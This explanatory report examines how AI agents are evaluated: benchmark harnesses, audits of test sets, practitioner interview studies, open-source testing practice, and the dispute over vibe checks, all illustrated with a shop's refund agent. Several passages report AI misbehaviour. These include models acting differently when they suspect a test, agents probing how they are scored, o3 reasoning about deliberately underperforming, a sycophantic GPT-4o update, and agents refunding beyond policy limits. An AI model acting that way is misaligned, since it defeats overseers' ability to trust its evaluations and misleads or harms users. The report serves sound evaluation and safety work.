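Cuadron and colleagues also measured how a different harness changes scores on τ-bench. Before every action that would change the database, their harness repeats the relevant rules to the model and requests confirmation from the simulated customer. It also removes old messages that no longer matter. A second model, or a second copy of the same one, handles these checks.

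| Model | Corrected airline tasks, plain harness | Corrected airline tasks, added checks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, medium reasoning | 78.9% | 82.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 72.1% | 80.3% |
| Qwen3-Thinking-235B | 58.5% | 78.2% |

The best and worst models were 20 points apart in the plain harness but less than 4 points apart with the added checks, a difference that could easily be due to chance on 50 tasks. A shop that already asks customers to confirm each refund might therefore gain much less from the highest-scoring model than a developer would expect from the plain-harness scores.

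The harness's effect also depended on the tasks. On the original, faulty airline tasks, the checks raised GPT-5's score by 17 points instead of 3. On the corrected retail tasks, Claude's score fell by about a point. The shop therefore can't adjust a published score by assuming that a particular harness adds a fixed number of points.

Other parts of the test setup can make scores incomparable too. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) used a different model to play the customer in τ²-bench, so its scores can't be compared with published ones. *Veritas* set up Terminal-Bench 4.0 in a new environment, where the reference solutions failed their own tests on 22 of 66 tasks. The solutions may work in the original environment, so the tasks aren't necessarily faulty, but an agent tested in the new one would have lost points for the same reasons.

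According to Sierra's *τ-Bench leaderboard*, published results rarely come with the prompts, settings and computing budgets behind them. The leaderboard links each entry to these details, and to complete transcripts where the submitter provides them. The shop can then at least check whether a listed agent had a step limit similar to the shop's, or an extra model reviewing its work.

### Behavior in tests

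A model might also behave differently when it suspects that it is being tested and no real money is at stake. The UK AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that recent models often say they suspect a test. The independent evaluator METR reported in August 2026 that agents in a July evaluation had tried to find out how they were scored.

A model that suspects it is being tested might score higher because it follows the rules more carefully, or lower because it holds back. Kirgis and colleagues cite a case in which OpenAI's o3 reasoned that it should deliberately answer physics questions wrong because doing too well would count against it.

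These findings mean that the shop can't assume a model will behave with real customers as it did in tests. Running more tasks and more trials doesn't help, because it only measures the model's behavior in tests more precisely. However, the findings don't show that any model handles refunds differently when it thinks the customer is simulated, and a model that suspects a test doesn't necessarily act on the suspicion.

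The shop's own product evals have the same weakness, but the shop can check them against real use. It can take a random sample of last week's requests, restore the database to its earlier state, and replay each conversation up to the agent's first decision. If the agent looked up the order in 99% of the live cases but 90% of the replays, or the other way around, the tests are a poor guide to its behavior. The shop can also make its evals harder to recognize as tests by using real customers' wording and ordinary names instead of "Test User 1".

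### What benchmarks are still good for

The shop can use benchmarks to decide which models are worth testing. The most useful scores come from tasks that resemble the shop's own and have had their errors fixed, with every model run in the same harness and the best ones still scoring well below 100%. Small gaps between scores are weak evidence that one model is better. On the banking tasks, the top three models score 51.3%, 50.7% and 50.5%, but with only about a hundred tasks, the 95% confidence interval for each score is roughly plus or minus 10 points.

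With scores this close, the shop can shortlist models by cost and speed. Artificial Analysis lists both for each task, and Sierra found that some models took nine times as long as others with similar accuracy. The shop would then run its own tasks on three or four candidates.

The shop can also borrow the structure of a benchmark's tasks. Inspect Evals offers τ²-bench tasks that a developer can run with a single command, and Harbor's *sierra-research/tau3-bench* (2026) packages 375 tasks from τ³-bench. These tasks have a customer's goal, a policy, a starting database and an expected final state, which the shop could fill in with its own orders and rules.

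The audits show what developers should change when they copy this format. If a task has several acceptable results, the grader should accept all of them. Cuadron and colleagues corrected one airline task whose answer key required a booking without bags, although the policy also allowed three free bags. If the right result is no refund, the grader should require evidence that the agent worked on the case, such as a record that it looked up the order and handed the case to staff.

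Benchmarks can also point to weaknesses that the shop should test for in its own agent. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* found that on τ-bench's airline tasks, one agent refunded $200 when the rules allowed $100, and another charged a customer $2,010 against a budget of $1,000. Sierra found that voice agents often fail at identity checks, because one misheard letter in a name or email address can block the rest of the task. If the shop planned a telephone version of its refund agent, it could test identity checks first.

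However, such findings can reflect how the benchmark grades agents as well as how the agents behave. Cuadron and colleagues report that each extra or missing database change cut the odds of success by 55% to 96%, while extra or missing lookups mattered much less. This is partly because τ-bench grades the final database, which lookups don't affect. The shop has good reason to test `issue_refund` especially thoroughly, but it can't conclude that skipping `look_up_order` is harmless.

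## Informal judgement and formal testing in practice

The shop can borrow a benchmark's task format, but it has to write the tasks itself. Many teams with agents in real use have not done this. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 such teams between April and November 2025, and 15 had no fixed set of tasks with expected results. These 15 relied on user feedback, monitoring of the live system, and A/B tests, which give different versions to different users and compare the results.

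The other five teams had built their own sets. One started from scratch with labels from experts, and four used material they already had, such as logs and support tickets. In fields without public data, collecting and labeling examples could take months.

### How teams check agents in real use

Pan and colleagues also ran a survey that received 306 replies. Of these, 86 were about agents in production or in a pilot, and only 31 of the 86 covered evaluation methods. Of those 31 respondents, 74% relied on people to check the agent's work, 52% used LLM judges and 42% used fixed rules. Even if the 31 had been a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for human review would be 57% to 86%.

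The researchers found respondents through events at Berkeley, an online course and their professional networks, so the sample wasn't random. Most of the teams they interviewed were in the Americas. They also looked only at agents that had reached users, which leaves out teams that gave up.

Human review in this survey includes more than testing, since in some of the companies a person approves each action before it happens. For example, one agent recommends how to fix an outage, and an engineer carries out the fix. This check can prevent a bad action, but it doesn't give the team a test to rerun after changing the prompt. If the shop's staff had to approve every refund, the shop would need to save their decisions to learn whether a new version of the agent was better. Those decisions could also serve as labels for its test set.

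Before building their tool, Lee and Kahng held five interviews with developers of products such as banking chatbots and call-center summaries, and heard about similar habits. The developers edited the prompt after each new failure and tried a few examples. One had spent two months adjusting prompts before deciding that "we just had to settle." The developers' test inputs varied and included irrelevant questions and topics that a client had banned, but the collections were often informal.

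### Test results that nobody can act on

A team can have evaluation results and still not know what to do with them. For *Results-Actionability Gap*, van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people between February and May 2025. The interviewees worked in organizations ranging from startups to Fortune 500 companies, mostly on products that, like the shop's agent, were built around other companies' models. The interviews revealed ten evaluation practices, four of which are ways of checking the product.

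| Practice | People who described it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Informal first checks | 12 | Trying prompts to get a feel for the answers |
| Feedback from users | 17 | Asking people to think aloud as they use the product |
| Work with experts | 15 | Having lawyers check legal answers |
| Automated tests | 13 | Checking whether an answer is grounded in the retrieved documents |

Three more practices concern test design: working out criteria, choosing measurements, and turning improvised checks into reusable ones. The last three are organizational, since people have to agree on what they are measuring, document it, and persuade colleagues that evaluation deserves time and money.

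Seventeen of the 19 interviewees described having evaluation results that a team can't turn into improvements, a problem van der Maden and colleagues call the results-actionability gap. One reason is that it's rarely clear what caused a low score. The problem could be the prompt, the model, the settings, the document search, or how these interact. One interviewee asked what to do with an average of 4.6 out of ten if nobody knew the cause.

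Another interviewee's team measured how well answers were grounded in customers' documents, partly because her colleagues objected to this measure least. When she asked what they would do about a score of 0.5, the best answer she got was "we'll monitor for trends." Nobody would say whether a bad score could lead them to withdraw the product.

The first problem is diagnosis, which error analysis and ablations can help with. If the shop finds that its agent announced a refund that was still a draft in three of ten transcripts, it knows where to look, which it wouldn't from an average score. The second problem is a lack of commitment. The shop needs to agree on a minimum score in advance, since better measurement won't solve this problem.

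These interviews can't show how common the gap is, because the researchers recruited people through professional networks, social media and conferences, and people who struggle with evaluation may be more willing to discuss it. But an earlier Microsoft study, which van der Maden and colleagues summarize, found similar difficulties at a company with far more resources. In that study, based on 26 interviews and 332 survey replies, teams spent 76.6% of their evaluation effort on manual testing, and only 36.3% had proper evaluation mechanisms.

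### Earlier evaluation and doubts about its results

Developers of coding agents described a more formal process a year later. For *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?*, Lyu, Williams and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 people from 12 organizations between February and May 2026. Teams increasingly set evaluation criteria early and used the results to guide development. One team built benchmarks for "almost every feature", and another had data scientists run evaluations after every deployment.

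Yet 18 of the 20 lacked a signal they trusted. They gave several reasons:

- Teams use existing software tests as the standard because they are available, even if the tests are out of date or reject a better solution.
- The same model and harness can score differently on two runs.
- Developers tune their agents to public benchmarks, which one interviewee said lost their value as a reference within about a quarter.
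- Running a full evaluation after every code change costs too much.

These doubts are well founded, since controlled studies have found faulty answer keys and large differences between identical runs. These problems are reasons to repair tests and repeat runs, but they don't suggest that a developer's impression would be more accurate.

Interviewees also described agents that got better or worse after a vendor updated the model, even though the team had changed nothing. Lyu and colleagues call this "change nothing, change everything". Rules and fallbacks that made up for the old model's weaknesses could hold back the new one, so teams had to reconsider their harness as well as rerun their tests.

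The samples in the 2025 and 2026 interviews differ too much to show whether the whole field is becoming more rigorous. Fifteen of the 20 people in the later study worked at large technology companies, and all of them built agents for software engineering. Code can be compiled and tested automatically, which Pan and colleagues describe as a rare advantage. In their study, an AI agent for insurance got feedback only through later financial losses or delays in approving patients' treatment.

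The high agreement rates in the follow-up survey of 80 developers are weaker evidence than they appear. Between 71% and 95% of respondents agreed with each change in working practice that the researchers had identified, but they were rating statements written from the interviews, which makes agreement easy. The researchers recruited 55 of the 80 through Prolific, a platform for finding survey participants, but excluded people who couldn't describe an agent they had built.

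### What open-source projects test

Repositories show which tests developers have written, so studying them avoids some of the problems of asking people. *An Empirical Study of Testing Practices in Open Source AI Agent Frameworks* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2025) covers tests in 39 agent frameworks and 439 applications built with them. Over 70% of the testing effort went into tools and workflows, which behave predictably, and less than 5% into the part that relies on the model to plan. Prompts appeared in around 1% of the tests.

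The sample probably makes testing practice look better than it is, because the researchers' final filter kept only applications with at least two test files. The filter removed 705 of 1,144 applications, though some of those may have had tests under file names the search didn't recognize. The study also covers only Python projects.

The 1% figure is also limited to unit tests, which check small pieces of code. A developer may instead evaluate a prompt by running the whole agent from a separate script or a private service. In *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps*, Dai, Openja and colleagues (2026) searched more broadly, in 157 open-source agents with at least 100 stars (users' bookmarks) each on GitHub in May 2026.

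| Kind of test | Projects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional software tests | 137 (87.3%) | Does the program clean up old workspaces correctly? |
| Security and safety tests | 95 (60.5%) | Does a browser agent stay off blocked websites? |
| Evals, benchmarks or adversarial tests | 78 (49.7%) | Does the agent choose the expected tools? |
| Tests with hostile inputs, such as hidden instructions | 8 (5.1%) | Does the agent resist instructions planted in a file? |

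About half the projects contained something that could test the agent's behavior as a whole. Dai and colleagues recorded whether such tests existed, but not whether they worked. Popular open-source projects also differ from a shop's private agent, whose tests outsiders cannot see.

Even the conventional tests have large gaps. Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests*, studied ten widely used agents, focusing on harness code that depends on the model's output, such as the code that reads a tool call and decides what to run. They measured how many lines of this code the projects' tests executed. They then used mutation testing, planting small faults in the code and counting how many made a test fail.

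| Agent | Lines executed by tests | Planted faults detected |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi Code | 93% | 71% |
| OpenClaw | 57% | 53% |
| Aider | 54% | 35% |
| Browser Use | 28% | 25% |
| RD-Agent | 5% | 4% |
| Average of all ten | 44% | 34% |

This doesn't show that developers neglect model-dependent code in particular, because tests executed only slightly more of the lines across the whole projects (49%). Tests covered 41% of the branches (the alternative paths a program can take at each decision) in model-dependent code, compared with 37% across the whole projects.

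Xiong and colleagues had an interest in finding a gap, because they were also presenting a tool that generates such tests. But the tool found 122 faults in these agents, and their developers had confirmed 69 of them by the time the paper was submitted, so real faults had gone uncaught without such tests.

Tests of this kind don't require a model. The shop can give its harness an invented call to `issue_refund` with the amount missing or written as "sixty-four" and check that no refund goes out. The result should be the same every time, so the unpredictability of language models is no reason to skip the test.

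### Where developers get their advice

Van der Maden and colleagues interviewed one person who complained that the frameworks she found were all academic and that nobody had tested them in a product. Her team built its own. Developers get much practical advice elsewhere, from sources such as Husain and Shankar's course, conferences like the AI Engineer World's Fair, and the engineering blogs of AI companies. The Agentic AI Foundation, a Linux Foundation organization that looks after shared standards such as MCP and AGENTS.md, has a working group on reliability.

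Independent developers also spread testing methods. Simon Willison, who co-created the web framework Django, asks new models to draw a pelican riding a bicycle and publishes the pictures on his blog. Readers can compare models on the same request, though they have to judge the pictures by eye.

Much of the best-known advice comes from people with something to sell.

| Source | What it offers developers | What it sells |
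|---|---|---|
| Husain and Shankar | A detailed guide to evaluation | A course on the subject |
| Anthropic | Engineering articles and documentation | Models and a coding agent |
| Arize | Articles and the open-source tool Phoenix | Evaluation software |
| Sierra | τ-bench and its leaderboard | Customer-service agents |
| Microsoft | Guides to its testing tools | Copilot and cloud services |

Commercial interests can affect which advice gets the most attention, though they don't make the advice wrong. A company that sells evaluation software has little reason to tell the shop that 30 tasks and a short script would be enough. A model vendor earns money each time a developer uses its model as an LLM judge. Anthropic nevertheless recommends grading with code wherever possible, and it has published a detailed account of the Claude Code faults that its own tests missed. Both go against its commercial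 interest, which makes them more credible.

All three interview studies recruited some of their participants at conferences or similar events, where people are more likely than the average developer to have heard of evals. Everyday practice may therefore be less formal than the studies suggest.

### How strong the evidence for the advice is

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, a review from August 2026, attempts to grade the evidence. Its author, Stephanie Jarmak, collected 164 scholarly works, 100 accounts from practitioners and other material, and derived 193 recommended practices and 13 leads for further research. Strong evidence means a controlled comparison or a similarly specific measurement of the claim itself. Directional evidence supports a mechanism or the direction of an effect but not the whole recommendation. Case reports count as corroborating evidence, and Jarmak lists null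 and conflicting results separately.

A practice needed support from at least one scholarly source or two independent practitioner accounts. Several retellings of the same incident counted as one account. A development team can likewise count five blog posts as one account if they all trace back to one company's experience.

Jarmak ranked 52 of the practices by urgency and compared the ranking with whether each had any strong evidence. The correlation was −0.004, so the most urgent advice was no more likely than the rest to have strong evidence. A lack of such evidence isn't always a fault, because some practices don't need a trial to justify them. For example, if the credentials for backups are kept separate from those an agent uses every day, a developer can test directly whether the agent can reach the backups. The same goes for enforcing the shop's 100-dollar limit in code. But a confident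 recommendation about whether a longer system prompt helps is of little use without a measurement.

Jarmak assigned the grades alone and reports no check of whether other readers would agree with them. She also didn't search three major databases of engineering research. When she re-examined 12 grades that seemed open to question, she lowered six because the source demonstrated a problem or a related result rather than the benefit of the proposed remedy. Much advice on agents has the same weakness. For example, a story about an agent that deleted a database doesn't prove that the author's preferred safeguard would have stopped it.

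Developers' ratings of a practice can't replace tests of it. In the survey by Lyu and colleagues, the highest-rated practice was turning recurring project knowledge into reusable skills, which 83.8% considered effective. Those who rated it may not have compared results with and without a skill. In controlled tests, most public skills made no measurable difference, though a skill about a team's own project may be more useful.

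### The dispute over vibe checks

In a vibe check, someone tries a few inputs by hand and judges the outputs by feel, without a fixed set of tasks or a written rule for passing. Often nobody saves the results. Reading transcripts for error analysis also relies on human judgement, but produces notes and counts that others can check.

Critics see the vibe check as a stopgap. Without saved inputs, a developer can't tell whether a new version still handles what the old one did. A handful of inputs misses most faults. If a change to the prompt cut the refund agent's success rate from 98% to 88%, all five test messages would still succeed 53% of the time. People also tend to try requests they expect to work. The method doesn't scale, because someone has to repeat it after every change to the prompt, the tools or the model.

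The refund agent's reply about the broken kettle would probably have passed a vibe check too, because it reads well, even though no refund went through.

Van der Maden and colleagues argue that vibe checks are necessary because of the kind of output language models produce. A general-purpose model can answer a request in many ways, users disagree about which answers are good, and there is often no correct answer to compare them with. A team may learn what it wants only by looking at outputs, which is how criteria drift happens. One interviewee called these checks "irreplaceable". Another kept a list of what he liked and disliked in generated stories, then turned it into criteria. The researchers conclude that developers need help making such checks more systematic, and that better metrics won't replace them.

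The interviews are good evidence that developers value vibe checks and use them to find criteria, but they do not compare products developed with and without vibe checks. The defense of vibe checks also supports human judgement more than it supports informality. One interviewee, who was building a creative writing assistant, ran the same kind of prompt for different characters, read the results aloud and gave each a mark out of ten in a large spreadsheet. She described her method as based on vibes, but she had fixed inputs and a record, so she could have compared two versions of her product.

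Critics of informal judgement can put too much trust in a score from a single run, which can be as unreliable as a first impression. When Jarmak ran two configurations of a coding agent once each, one scored 0.054 higher than the other, largely because it scored 0.300 higher on one task. When she ran each configuration three times, the lead shrank to 0.0035 and the difference on that task disappeared.

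Advocates of informal judgement and advocates of formal testing are mostly right about different tasks. Reading outputs without a set test is a good way to discover what matters but a poor way to check whether a known behavior has changed. It is harder to decide what to do when a developer's impression and a measurement disagree.

### When impressions and metrics disagree

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions.

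According to the account OpenAI published that May, the standard evaluations had looked good, and A/B tests suggested that users liked the new version. In hands-on sessions that OpenAI calls vibe checks, some expert testers had felt that the model's behavior was slightly off. OpenAI's release tests did not evaluate sycophancy, and the company released the new version because the evaluations and A/B tests were positive. It later called that the wrong decision and promised to let qualitative concerns block a release even when the metrics look good.

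The case supports the defenders on an important point, since people noticed a problem that no release test measured, and more tests of the same kind would have missed it too. But it doesn't show that feelings are more reliable than metrics in general. The A/B tests reflected users' reactions, which were favorable. The update had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to training, which OpenAI thinks weakened the model's defenses against sycophancy. People like flattering answers, so users' quick approval was a poor guide to whether an answer was good for them.

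The testers' unease looks more decisive in hindsight than it was. OpenAI hasn't reported how often testers feel uneasy about updates that cause no trouble. If they feel uneasy before most releases, their concern is weak evidence on its own. They also couldn't point to a number or an agreed rule that would have stopped the release, which is what critics object to about vibe checks.

An interviewee described to van der Maden and colleagues a smaller case in which intuition failed. His team was developing a chatbot for training support, and its tone seemed fine to them. A young Black woman who tried it found it "really patronizing". One person's reaction doesn't establish how many users would agree, but the team couldn't have discovered her reaction by repeating their own vibe checks, which would only have made them more confident.

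A conventional metric probably wouldn't have detected the problem either, unless someone already knew to measure condescension. Asking a different person helped, but the team still couldn't tell from her comment whether to change the instructions about tone, the chatbot's persona or the length of its replies.

If the head of customer service thinks a new prompt makes the refund agent sound cold, even though the pass rate hasn't changed, the shop can test that impression. It can take 20 real requests, generate a reply to each with the old and new prompts, and hide which prompt produced which reply. Customers of different ages and backgrounds then judge one pair each and choose the reply they would rather receive. If they prefer the old prompt's reply in 16 of the 20 pairs, the sign test gives a p-value of about 0.01, and the shop has good reason to hold back the release. If they split evenly,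 the new prompt may still sound cold on a few kinds of request, such as those the agent refuses, and the shop can repeat the comparison with those alone.
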